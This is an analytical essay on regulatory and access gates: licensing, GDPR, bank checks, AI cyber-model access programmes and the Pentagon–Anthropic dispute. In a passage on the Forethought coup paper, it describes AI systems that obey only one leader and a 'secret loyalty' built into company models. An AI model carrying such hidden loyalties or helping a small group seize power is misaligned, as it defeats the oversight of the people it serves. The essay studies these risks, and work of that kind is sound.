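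Tighter gates can protect established firms in a market in two ways. A rule may impose a fixed cost that weighs more on small firms, or incumbents may shape the rule to suit themselves. Either can happen without the other, so a rule written without any lobbying can still drive out half the small firms in an industry.

### The arithmetic of a fixed cost

Suppose a rule makes every firm hire a compliance officer and pay for an outside audit, which together cost each firm $500,000 a year. That is 50% of revenue for a firm that takes in $1 million, but 0.05% for a firm that takes in $1 billion. A levy of 1% of revenue would take the same share from both.

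The large firm might even come out ahead. If it keeps 20 cents of profit from each extra dollar of sales, it needs $2.5 million in new sales, or 0.25% of its revenue, to cover the cost. It could easily win that much if a few small competitors closed.

Delay also hurts small firms more than large ones. If the three enzyme founders have $60,000 in savings and spend $20,000 a month, waiting two weeks for a bank to complete its checks would use up about 15% of their savings. A large company would keep selling its other products while it waited.

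AI can reduce some of these costs. If agents did most of the paperwork and cut the cost of complying from $500,000 to $50,000, the burden on the small firm would fall from 50% of revenue to 5%. But AI cannot give a new firm years in business or satisfied past customers. Gatekeepers who stop trusting documents because AI can produce them so easily will probably ask for that kind of track record instead, which established firms already have.

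### Stigler and Yandle

In *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler explained why incumbents might want regulation. He concluded that "regulation is acquired by the industry and designed and operated primarily for its benefit" (quoted in Dickinson). Politicians need votes and money, and an industry can supply both in return for things only the state can give, such as subsidies, help with fixing prices, and limits on new entrants or substitutes. In James Q. Wilson's terms this is client politics, which meets little resistance.

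Stigler tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits because trucks were taking their business. He found that limits tended to be higher where farmers used many trucks, and where railways mostly carried freight over distances too long for trucks to compete.

Bruce Yandle added a second group of supporters in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983). Baptists in the American South campaigned for bans on Sunday alcohol sales because they thought the sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the bans too because they closed legal competitors one day a week. A politician could accept the bootleggers' support while repeating the Baptists' arguments in public.

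The investor Marc Andreessen applied Yandle's idea to AI in 2023. He described people who fear AI as the Baptists and companies that would profit from a licence as the bootleggers. He also had an interest in the matter, because his firm invests in start-ups that a licence might keep out.

Dickinson thinks lawmakers should mostly leave new technology to the general law of fraud, contract and injury, because companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape any special rules. His approach is a good way to avoid entrenching established firms, since a start-up pays nothing until it harms somebody. But lawsuits and prosecutions do little against a fraudster nobody can find.

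### Capture or sincere agreement

A company may support a rule because it thinks the rule is right. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), edited by Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, sets a demanding test for claims of regulatory capture. The critic has to describe what the public interest required, show that the rule moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and show that the industry intended this and did something that plausibly caused it. A company's public support for a rule does not meet any part of the test.

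Drafts and correspondence would help show whether a company's support for a rule is sincere, especially if a lobbyist's wording appears in the final text and hurts only the lobbyist's rivals. It would also help to know what the company says when the rule turns out to cost it more than its competitors, since a sincere supporter should mostly keep supporting the rule.

OpenAI's record does not fit either story easily. In 2023, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, Sam Altman asked Congress for an agency to license AI efforts "above a certain scale of capabilities", and Microsoft's president soon said something similar. A market leader was asking for limits on entry, as Stigler's theory would predict. But two years later Altman told a Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous, and by June 2026 OpenAI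 was proposing compulsory testing that could not block a release. If OpenAI had seen a licence as protection from its rivals, it would presumably have kept asking for one.

Anthropic has been more consistent. It endorsed California's SB 53 before the legislature passed it, even though the law's heaviest duties fall on companies like Anthropic. The endorsement is some evidence of sincerity, but a company that already publishes safety reports also gains when the law makes its rivals publish them.

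The federal framework of August 2026 exempts open-weight models, which is evidence against capture by the closed-model developers. Open-weight models are the closest substitute for these developers' products, so under Stigler's theory the developers would want them limited.

### What happened to small firms under other rules

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, is probably the best-studied recent case. It limits what companies may do with personal data, and most of its duties apply to firms of every size.

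Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), tracked more than 27,000 websites and their outside suppliers of services such as advertising and visitor statistics. In the week after GDPR enforcement began, websites used 15% fewer of these suppliers for EU visitors. They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so relative concentration in the supplier market rose by 17%, mainly because Google and Facebook gained share. Both effects had faded overall by the end of 2018, though the effect on advertising suppliers lasted.

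In *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), Janssen, Kesler and colleagues studied 4.1 million apps in Google's store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR led about a third of available apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. The law affected the whole store at once, so they had no unaffected apps for comparison, and other changes at the store may explain part of the drop. Many of the apps that left had few users. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can tell in advance which ones will become popular.

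These effects of the GDPR did not depend on regulatory capture. Large American technology companies had lobbied against much of it, and two of them gained market share anyway.

Occupational licences have stronger and longer-lasting effects. Kleiner and Krueger (2013) surveyed American workers and found that those with a required licence earned about 18% more than similar workers without one. This gap could partly reflect differences in ability that a survey cannot measure, so Blair and Chung (2019) compared neighbouring areas on either side of state borders where only one state licensed an occupation. They found that licensing reduced the number of people in the occupation by 17% to 27%. Kleiner and Soltas (2023) also used differences between states and estimated that licensing an occupation raised wages by 15% and cut employment by 29%. Consumers valued licensed work more, which offset much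 of the increase in prices, but Kleiner and Soltas still found an overall loss.

New York's virtual-currency licence, the BitLicense, is closer to the finance gates. From 2015 a company needed it to hold or exchange virtual currency for New Yorkers. The application fee was $5,000, but the exchange Bitstamp said applying cost it about $100,000 in total. At least ten companies, including the exchange Kraken, stopped serving New Yorkers in the summer of 2015. By January 2017 the state had issued only three BitLicenses. In 2020 it created an easier, conditional licence for newcomers that worked with an approved firm. PayPal was the first company to get one.

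These counts have no comparison group, and some companies left because they objected to the disclosure rules rather than the cost. The licence also did some good. The exchange FTX never obtained New York's approval, so New Yorkers could not open accounts on its American platform before it collapsed in 2022.

The GDPR's effect on website suppliers mostly disappeared within months, while professional licences have kept people out of occupations for decades. One likely reason is that firms could keep operating while they worked out how to comply with the GDPR, whereas someone without a licence cannot start. A licence for AI models would therefore probably protect established firms more than a disclosure rule that cost the same to comply with.

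### The 2023 case against licensing AI

In June 2023, soon after Altman's request, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argued against it in AI as Normal Technology's *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Malicious developers will ignore a licence, so the state has to find them, for instance by making data centres report customers who use a lot of computing power.
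2. The cost of training a model of any given capability keeps falling, so more and more people can afford it.
3. Enforcement therefore needs ever more surveillance and international cooperation, and at best delays the spread of a capability by a few years.
4. Meanwhile only a handful of licensed companies can build the best models, which makes the market more concentrated and gives those companies more influence over policy.

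As evidence of the falling cost, they noted that training an image classifier to the same standard became 44 times cheaper between 2012 and 2019. They also estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open models, cost less than $1 million to train. Training took 60 days on 384 chips, or about 553,000 chip-hours, which comes to almost $800,000 at $1.44 an hour, the lowest rental price they quoted.

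A licence that nobody can enforce could still stifle competition, because law-abiding firms obey rules that criminals ignore. It could keep an honest start-up out of the market and have no effect on a fraud ring.

A 2026 forecast supports the second premise. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2026), Anthropic predicted that many other developers would have models as capable as Mythos within 6 to 12 months. If that is right, a licence tied to a fixed level of capability would gain months rather than the few years that Kapoor and Narayanan allowed.

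Kapoor and Narayanan's claim about enforcement has held up less well for the most capable closed models. Building the best model still costs enormous sums, even as matching last year's gets cheaper, so the number of companies at the frontier has stayed small. In June the Commerce Department sent one letter, and Anthropic withdrew its models the same evening, without any need to monitor data centres. The claim still holds for open models and for developers outside American reach.

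The warning about concentration is harder to judge. A few companies came to dominate frontier AI without any licensing requirement, because chips and data centres cost so much. Licensing could still make this concentration worse.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worried about *monoculture*, in which thousands of apps depend on one model and share its flaws. The June shutdown revealed a related weakness, since one government order cut off every customer at once. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred executives, including people from Adobe, Zoom and Google, asked the administration to lift the ban. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank, predicted that companies would spend their time "competing for political favors" instead of customers. That is close to what Kapoor and Narayanan feared, although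 the cause was an emergency order rather than a licensing agency.

Carpenter (2024) reached a similar conclusion about an FDA-style licence, but because the product a regulator would approve is hard to define and nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. Both problems could favour established firms, because a company needs staff who can spend months negotiating what counts as a "model" or an acceptable risk.

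### Rules that exempt small firms

Judged by cost alone, however, the new state laws on frontier AI slightly favour newcomers. Their heaviest duties apply only to firms with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for which a duty that costs $500,000 takes at most 0.1% of revenue. A start-up below the threshold avoids those duties, as does a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet.

Thresholds can discourage growth. Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen (2016) studied French labour laws that add many duties once a firm has 50 employees, and found an unusually large number of firms just below that size. This effect is unlikely to matter much for AI developers unless their duties turn out to cost far more than 0.1%, because hardly any company would turn away customers at $499 million in revenue to avoid a cost that small.

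The thresholds do not help small firms at the other gates. Banks have to identify three-person companies as well as multinationals, and a state ban on AI therapy applies to two-person start-ups too. Treasury gave the cost to small businesses as a reason for ending American ownership reports. The fixed-cost argument does support some relief, but a simpler form or a longer deadline would also provide it, and small firms are among the victims of fraud by anonymous companies.

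Rules that exempt small firms can still affect them by making AI developers stricter with their customers. This is clearest with models that can find and exploit software flaws.

### Who got access to Mythos

According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the first outside users of Mythos Preview in April were Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered participants up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

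JPMorganChase was the only bank in the first group, according to S&P Global. GARP (2026), an association of risk managers, quotes a Federal Reserve vice chair saying that banks of all sizes were worried about access. Some community bank leaders told ProSight, a banking association, that they would rely on industry groups and big banks to warn them of problems.

At first, Anthropic's Project Glasswing cybersecurity programme had no public application form for most organisations. They spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including more from power, water, healthcare and communications. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a Financial Times report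 that NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency were among those admitted.

An attack on the software of any of the new members could be catastrophic. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of them could affect more than 100 million people. A company whose software runs 3,000 small clinics would fall far short of that number, however good its engineers were.

It makes sense to start with widely used software because fixing it protects everyone who uses it. Mythos Preview found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system used in firewalls, and small firms that run OpenBSD got the fix without needing access to the model. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Small users of software therefore gained from Glasswing, but small security companies were worse off because they could not get the model that CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks could build on.

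None of this requires regulatory capture. In *Protection without Capture* (2004), Carpenter showed that even a neutral regulator tends to approve familiar firms sooner, because it knows more about them and fears making a mistake. Anthropic had the same reason to begin with organisations it already knew, though it is not a regulator.

### The application route since October

On 6 October 2026 Anthropic opened a public route to its Mythos models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers:

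| Tier | Who can apply | Main conditions | User limit | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Verified identity, a description of the security work, basic account security | None by default | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Proof of professional testing work, background checks, stricter account security | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
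| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authority to test critical systems, review in collaboration with the US government | 25 | None |

This is much fairer to small firms than lobbying was, because they can read the conditions and try to meet them, but it came six months after the first partners got access.

Suppose two experienced testers left a large security firm in September 2026 to start their own. They could apply for Defense Access immediately. For Red Team Access, which allows authorised test attacks, a testing firm can show an industry accreditation or recent credit for a flaw in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. Small firms without such proof can instead qualify with a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and a report, contract or client reference from the past 12 months. The two testers would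 have to wait until September 2027, or find a new flaw and get their firm credited for it. Even then, they would need separate approval to use the model on client work. A tester working alone with AI agents cannot apply for this tier at all, however much work the agents do.

Existing Glasswing members move into Specialized Access, the tier with the fewest restrictions, while new applicants have to explain which tasks they cannot do with Red Team Access.

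OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals and organisations can apply for Blue, but only organisations can get Red. OpenAI says it considers the applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity field. The last criterion favours organisations with many customers. Blue approval does not reduce refusals on the newest GPT-6.2 models, so on those models an independent researcher with Blue gets the same safeguards as any other user.

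The programme has grown quickly, though. In April, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* reported plans to reach thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. By September, OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) reported 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces.

### What smaller organisations were left with

Both companies have offered subsidies to small defenders. In September OpenAI committed $1 billion to Daybreak access, training and support for groups such as water utilities, community banks, local governments and non-profits. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* reports that the money is credit for OpenAI's own products, which the company wants recipients to use within six months. Organisations that come to rely on these products may then have to pay for them. OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak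 access credits* warns that expressing interest does not guarantee funding or access to a model.

Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced in August that the model was available in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning product, and that a new $35 million fund would help secure open-source software. According to SecurityWeek, the fund is starting with a few larger grants.

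Firms without access also had cheaper tools. Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026) reported that it is nearly impossible for small and medium-sized firms to use the most advanced American models consistently. But it reported that Aisle, a security company that combines several models, found six of 18 recently disclosed flaws in the widely used software curl, while Mythos Preview found one. The comparison covers only one batch of flaws in one program, and Aisle has specialists that a small firm such as a dental practice lacks. Still, the result suggests that exclusive access gave the first Glasswing members less of an advantage than the rush to join implied.

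Showing that these programmes entrench incumbents would require comparing similar security firms with and without access on the flaws they found, the customers they won and whether they survived. No such comparison appears to exist yet.

The rules on selling to customers may matter more in the long run than the rules on who can use the models. Anthropic requires separate approval for each security service or product that a firm offers to others, and does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model. OpenAI bars Daybreak users from extending their access to customers and refers those who want to do so to a partner programme. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* gives Cloudflare and Cisco as examples of companies that can build OpenAI's cyber models into their products. A small vendor outside the programme has to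 compete with them using a model that refuses more requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI also sell security products, so they are deciding which of their competitors may build on their best models. Competition law can in principle stop a dominant company from shutting out a rival this way. But a vendor they rejected would struggle to prove a violation, because Anthropic or OpenAI could always cite concern about misuse, and that might well be the real reason.

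## Whether tighter gates enlarge state power

A vendor that Anthropic or OpenAI turns away can look for another supplier, but someone whom the government shuts out of every bank cannot switch to another one. A government can use that power against fraud rings or against its critics, with much the same staff, records and laws.

*Pluralism* means that many independent groups can organise, compete and oppose those in power. Most opposition groups eventually need to form a legal body, hold money and publish, so a gate on any of these is also a gate on opposition.

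### The narrow corridor

In *The Narrow Corridor* (2019), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that liberty needs a state strong enough to enforce the law and a society organised well enough to restrain that state. They borrow Thomas Hobbes's name for the state, Leviathan. An *absent Leviathan* is too weak to protect people from gangs or clans, while a *despotic Leviathan* is one that nobody can restrain, so people live at the mercy of its officials. Liberty survives only in the corridor between the two, and a country stays there only while state and society keep gaining strength together.

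A tighter gate adds to what Mann called infrastructural power, the state's reach into society. Under this theory, more of that power can increase liberty or reduce it. For example, a register of company owners helps a country where gangs launder money through front companies, but a president whom the courts obey can use it to find out who funds his rivals.

The theory's main weakness is that nobody can measure where a country stands until it has left the corridor, so supporters and opponents of a gate can both cite the theory.

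In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that performs at least as well as highly skilled adults across a wide range of mental tasks. They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side.

Governments can regulate only what they can see, and until now they have needed people to look at camera footage and read files. AI reduces the labor this takes, which could make states more despotic. But private groups get the same tools, and can use them to build financial structures too intricate for an inspector to follow, invent identities, or generate so much activity through AI agents that officials lose track. Bullock and colleagues expect an arms race between those who want to make society transparent and those who want to stay hidden.

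The paper describes two possible outcomes but doesn't estimate how likely either is. One study it cites suggests that despotism may develop more slowly than the technology would allow. In that study, a tax department tested a model that detected bogus firms, and inspections confirmed that the firms did not exist, but the department had no clear process for acting on the results.

They also count every group that gains power from AI as part of society. In Acemoglu and Robinson's theory, society matters because it can hold the state to account. A fraud ring that uses AI weakens the state without holding it to account, so a gate that stops the ring reduces liberty only if it also stops groups that do hold the state to account.

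### Why Hammond expects one or the other

Samuel Hammond, who co-wrote the paper, had made a bolder forecast in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a set of three essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He asks readers to imagine everyone suddenly having cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could get used to the loss of privacy, shield their homes, or demand a state strong enough to inspect everybody's glasses. He thinks AI will force similar choices, and that a small dangerous minority can set the rules for everyone. He notes that after the attacks of September 2001, governments built security controls that he considers an overreaction, and kept them after the fear subsided.

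In the second Foundation for American Innovation essay, Hammond expects liberal governments to weaken first because constitutional rights limit what officials may monitor but hardly limit employers, landlords or platforms, and because private firms adopt AI faster than governments. He predicts that governments will be tempted into a totalitarian clampdown once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty. A study he cites of the American civil service between 1817 and 1905 supports part of this argument, since the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs made distant officials easier to monitor.

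His third Foundation for American Innovation essay describes a scenario in which government barely adapts. Gated communities and private networks take over security, and by the 2040s infrastructure companies decide who may deploy an AI system.

Some of this resembles 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI ran their own identity checks for powerful cyber models. But the state still told Anthropic whom to cut off and helped choose who got access next. Hammond treats private and state control as alternatives, whereas the American government has mostly worked through private gatekeepers. A company can then run checks that a constitution would forbid an official to run, so private and state power may grow together.

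### The argument for very strict gates

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher, makes the strongest case for strictness in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. His main example is a world in which anyone could make a nuclear weapon from common materials. Applied to gates, the argument has five premises:

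1. Some future technology may let a small group cause mass destruction cheaply.
2. In a large population, a few people would use it.
3. Punishing them afterwards would be too late, so the state has to stop them beforehand.
4. Only much stronger policing, in every country, could reliably do this.
5. The danger outweighs what people would lose by living under such policing.

Humanity has so far survived every technology it has invented. Critics cite this against the first premise, but it is weak evidence, because nobody would be left to record a fatal invention and because it was luck that nuclear weapons require rare materials. A better objection is that new technology also improves defence. A world with fast vaccines and well-patched software can survive tools that would have ruined an earlier one.

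The second premise seems true, since a few people have always wanted to kill as many others as possible. Most of them have been incompetent, and carrying out a plan usually required helpers who might expose it. AI weakens both protections if it supplies the skill and replaces the helpers.

The third premise holds only if there is no easier place to intervene. DNA screening is such a place, and it intrudes on far fewer people than monitoring everyone who asks an AI model about biology.

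An invented example shows how much the fourth premise requires. Suppose a million people could obtain a black-ball weapon, and each year one in a million of them would use it. There would be one attack a year on average, and a 63% chance of at least one in the first year. A gate that stopped 90% of attempts would reduce the average to one attack a decade, leaving a 63% chance of at least one within ten years. Cutting the ten-year risk to 1% would require a gate that stopped 99.9% of attempts and worked in every country where the weapon could be made.

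No gate in the record up to December 2026 comes near that. If Bostrom's premises are true, a slightly stricter bank check would do almost nothing against this danger, and only near-total surveillance would be adequate. He describes one possible version, in which everyone wears a tag around the neck and AI monitors its cameras and microphones, but he does not recommend building it now.

The fifth premise is the hardest to defend, because a state with that much power could itself devastate a civilisation. Governments killed tens of millions of their own people in the twentieth century, while the deadliest attack by a private group, in September 2001, killed nearly 3,000. AI could change that ratio, but anyone arguing for giving the state such power has to show that it will. Bostrom acknowledges the danger of tyranny but leaves open how the risks balance.

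His argument also applies only to weapons that could devastate a civilisation. It may justify a very strict gate on DNA synthesis, but it does not support stricter licences for therapists or identity checks on people who want to post online.

### Who is likeliest to seize power

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson and colleagues, also looks at small groups, but ones that already have the access the gates control. It concludes that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects are the most likely to use AI to stage a coup.

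Dictators have needed soldiers, clerks and workers, any of whom might refuse. AI that can replace these people removes that check, and Davidson and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. A leader could staff the army or civil service with AI systems that obey only him. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into its systems that later carries over into military equipment. Or a few executives and officials could keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan, hack and design weapons.

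This is a reasoned judgement about AI that surpasses top human experts, and there are no past coups of this kind to test it against. The first two routes also depend on institutions putting AI in positions of trust. But the argument about access seems sound, because a stranger who wants to seize a state with AI has to obtain the models, the computers and a way into the armed forces, while a president or chief executive already has some of these.

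The third route matters most for gates, because a rule that restricts a model to officials and a few companies reduces misuse by outsiders but increases the advantage of insiders. Forethought therefore wants developers to share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and armed forces to buy AI from more than one provider. It also favours more government oversight of AI companies, and would apply some of the strictest gates to the people who run the others, for example a rule that no single person may direct enough military AI to stage a coup.

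Bostrom and Davidson could both be right, in which case the dangerous policy would be to check outsiders ever more closely while leaving insiders to police themselves. The unpublished August framework tends slightly toward that policy, since outsiders cannot see how officials choose who gets a model early.

### A gate that never fails

If a state could check everyone perfectly at no cost, it would always know who an applicant was and what she intended, decide instantly, and apply its rules exactly as written. Several complaints about gates would then disappear. No compliance bill would ruin small firms, no honest founder would wait two weeks for an account, and no fraudster would get in on the twentieth try. The question of who writes the conditions would remain.

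Alabama used company registration against the civil rights movement. In 1956 the state's attorney general sued the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) because it had not registered as an out-of-state corporation. A state judge barred it from operating and ordered it to hand over its membership lists. The NAACP refused, because members could have lost their jobs or been killed if their names were disclosed. The US Supreme Court protected the lists in 1958, but the organisation could not work in Alabama again until 1964. Under a perfect gate, the NAACP could not have operated unregistered, and the state would already have had its members' names.

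The Polish trade union Solidarity depended on its bank not knowing what a withdrawal was for. In December 1981, ten days before the government imposed martial law, activists in Wrocław withdrew 80 million złoty of the union's money and hid it. If the bank had known the purpose, it would have kept the money. The movement survived underground for years, with illegal presses and smuggled equipment, and won the elections of 1989.

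Publishing has the longest record. In his first essay for the Foundation for American Innovation, Hammond describes how English religious radicals found one another in print after Parliament's control of the press collapsed. The collapse came in 1641, when Parliament abolished the court that enforced press licensing, not in 1643, as Hammond writes. Parliament tried to restore licensing by law in 1643, but many printers ignored the law, which they could not have done under a perfect gate.

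Other movements, such as Britain's law-abiding suffragists, would have passed the gates, since they banked openly and published their own newspaper legally. The militant suffragettes would have had more trouble, because the government tried in 1913 to stop printers from producing their newspaper. A perfect gate is therefore most dangerous to movements that an unjust law already forbids, including some of those that later generations admire most.

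It would also stop groups that deserve no admiration. In 1928 the Supreme Court let New York use a disclosure law to demand the Ku Klux Klan's membership lists. The Court later refused to enforce a much similar order against the NAACP, and distinguished the two cases by the Klan's violence. A machine that applies rules exactly as written could have made that distinction only if somebody had written it down first.

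Many laws are tolerable only because officials ignore small violations, and perfect enforcement would also end that leniency. Bullock and colleagues give the example of drivers who roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but seldom punished. Tesla's driving software learned the habit from people, and in 2022 the American road safety regulator had the company recall it. Bullock and colleagues hope automation will push legislatures to fix each law before enforcing it fully. But people have often learned that a ban was pointless by seeing others break it without doing harm, and perfect enforcement would prevent that.

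Defenders of the perfect gate have one good reply, which is that weak enforcement also helps tyrants. When thousands of people break a rule, officials can choose whom to punish, and Alabama may have benefited from this. A state that enforced every rule against everyone would lose this pretext for singling people out, and if its officials also had to pass perfect gates, none could search a bank record without a warrant. The weakness in this reply is that the state would operate both the gates on the public and the gates on its own officials.

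### Gates used against opponents

Real governments have already used imperfect gates this way, with mixed results in court.

Canada's case began with about three weeks of protests against COVID-19 rules, in which trucks blocked central Ottawa and several border crossings. On 14 February 2022 the government invoked the Emergencies Act for the first time. One of its orders told banks to freeze the assets of people involved and pass information about them to the police or the intelligence service. Testimony to Parliament on openparliament.ca (2022) put the total frozen at about 260 accounts holding C$7.8 million, an average of C$30,000 each. The government revoked the emergency on 23 February.

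A commission required by the Act concluded in 2023 that the government had met the legal standard, but the courts disagreed. A Federal Court judge ruled in January 2024 that freezing the accounts had violated the owners' rights, JURIST (2024) reported, and criticised the lack of an objective standard for banks to apply before freezing them. Three Federal Court of Appeal judges upheld his ruling in *2026 FCA 6* (2026), finding that the government had not shown reasonable grounds to believe that a national emergency existed or that ordinary laws could not cope. Banks had to report anyone they had "reason to believe" was covered, without a warrant or a set procedure. A legal commentary on Mondaq says this in effect turned banks into agents of the police.

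The outcome is still open. *Lower courts' reasoning 'neuters' Emergencies Act, government tells Supreme Court* (Bronskill, 2026) reports the government's argument that judges were second-guessing it with hindsight. On 22 October 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to hear the appeal, according to *Emergencies Act Case* (2026) by the CCLA, the civil liberties association that brought one of the challenges. The freezes lasted little more than a week, and the appeal judges ruled on them almost four years later.

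Nigeria used its rules on terrorist financing against protesters. In October 2020, large crowds protested against a police unit known for torture and extortion. The central bank then obtained a court order freezing 20 accounts linked to the protests for 90 days, citing suspected terrorist financing. The court lifted the freeze in February 2021, after the two sides agreed to end the case. By then, one of the groups that supported the protests had switched to bitcoin donations. Also in February, the central bank told banks to close the accounts of customers who traded in cryptocurrency. It had wider reasons for this, but the order also made it harder for protesters to use bitcoin to get around controls on bank accounts.

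In the United States, conservatives have complained for years that banks close accounts for political reasons, in part because officials pressure them informally. After a school shooting in 2018, the head of New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to consider the reputational risks of dealing with the National Rifle Association. The Supreme Court held unanimously in 2024 that the association had plausibly alleged a violation of free speech, because an official may not coerce private firms into punishing somebody's views. That rule still stands, although an appeals court dismissed the claim against her the next year, ruling that she had immunity.

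It is unclear how often banks do this on their own. Reuters searched more than 8,000 complaints to the federal consumer bureau about closed accounts and found 35 that mentioned politics, religion or similar terms. But many customers never learn the reason, because the law bars banks from disclosing that they have filed a suspicious activity report. President Trump, who says that banks dropped him too, ordered regulators in August 2025 to stop treating reputation as a risk and to look for accounts closed in the past for political reasons. The order protects customers from one kind of pressure, but it also gives the administration a reason to investigate banks whose choices it dislikes.

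### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The most important case for AI concerns government purchasing. In late 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to let it use Claude, the company's AI model, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel its services as essential to national security.

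Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. According to Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), no American company had been designated a supply chain risk before. Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief that it had to sue in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two statutes.

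The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (27 August 2026) sided with Anthropic. Judge Rita Lin found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech and denied it due process. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum, which it wrote after two of the three actions the memorandum was meant to justify. Officials had first claimed that Anthropic could access its models once they were running on military systems, then backed away from that claim. Lin also thought it implausible that the government feared sabotage from a company whose services it had just threatened to requisition.

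The appeals court in Washington, which had declined in April to pause the other designation, upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that the Pentagon reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it from performing tasks the Pentagon considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026). The dissenting judge did not think the law treats a contractor's open and honest restrictions as a supply chain risk (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

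Both rulings stood at the end of September. The Pentagon could remove Claude from its systems and keep it out of defence work, but the California ruling still barred the wider penalties. Hegseth had a fair point that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide how the armed forces operate, and Judge Lin agreed that the Pentagon may choose its vendors. But punishing the company's unrelated business went well beyond that choice. A company the size of Anthropic could afford two lawsuits at once, but most of its customers could not, and a small firm facing the same threat would probably have agreed by the deadline.

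### What safeguards prevent and what they cost

Published criteria prevent officials from quietly favouring friends, because rejected applicants can compare themselves with those who were accepted. They would have helped the security firms left off the June list of organisations allowed to use Mythos 5. But evaders can read the criteria too and stay just below each threshold. Criteria also do little when they depend on a word as vague as "risk". Two courts applied that word to the same company in the same dispute and reached opposite results.

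Giving people reasons and a right of appeal lets them correct a mistake or expose a grudge. The Pentagon dated one of its decisions on Anthropic 3 March, but the company did not receive it until 19 March and was left uncertain in the meantime. Explanations can also warn a criminal that investigators have noticed him, which is why banks must keep their suspicious activity reports secret. An independent reviewer who sees the secret evidence is a reasonable compromise. The speed of an appeal matters as much as the right to one. The three enzyme founders would run out of savings in three months, so an appeal that took six would not help them.

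Expiry dates work against the build-up of controls that Leicht predicts and Hammond saw after 2001. Canada's Emergencies Act limits a public order emergency to 30 days unless Parliament extends it, and requires an inquiry afterwards. The American record is less encouraging, because Congress repeatedly renewed the parts of the 2001 Patriot Act that had expiry dates, though it let some lapse in 2020. Renewal at least requires a vote, but a useful gate can also lapse through neglect, as DNA screening did in 2025.

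Dividing authority between agencies and outside evaluators makes it harder for one official to act on a grudge, but the effect depends on which of them can refuse an applicant. For example, three independent bodies might each recognise 90% of dangerous applicants and go along with a politically motivated refusal one time in three.

| | Dangerous applicant refused | Political opponent refused |
|---|---|---|
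| Any one body can refuse | 99.9% | 70% |
| All three must agree to refuse | 73% | 4% |

The first rule suits a gate on dangerous pathogens, where one mistake could be catastrophic and few opposition groups need to pass through. The second suits bank accounts and company registration. Real bodies are less independent than this, especially if one president appoints all their heads or the evaluators depend on AI developers for fees. Adding reviewers also gives more people access to a dangerous model.

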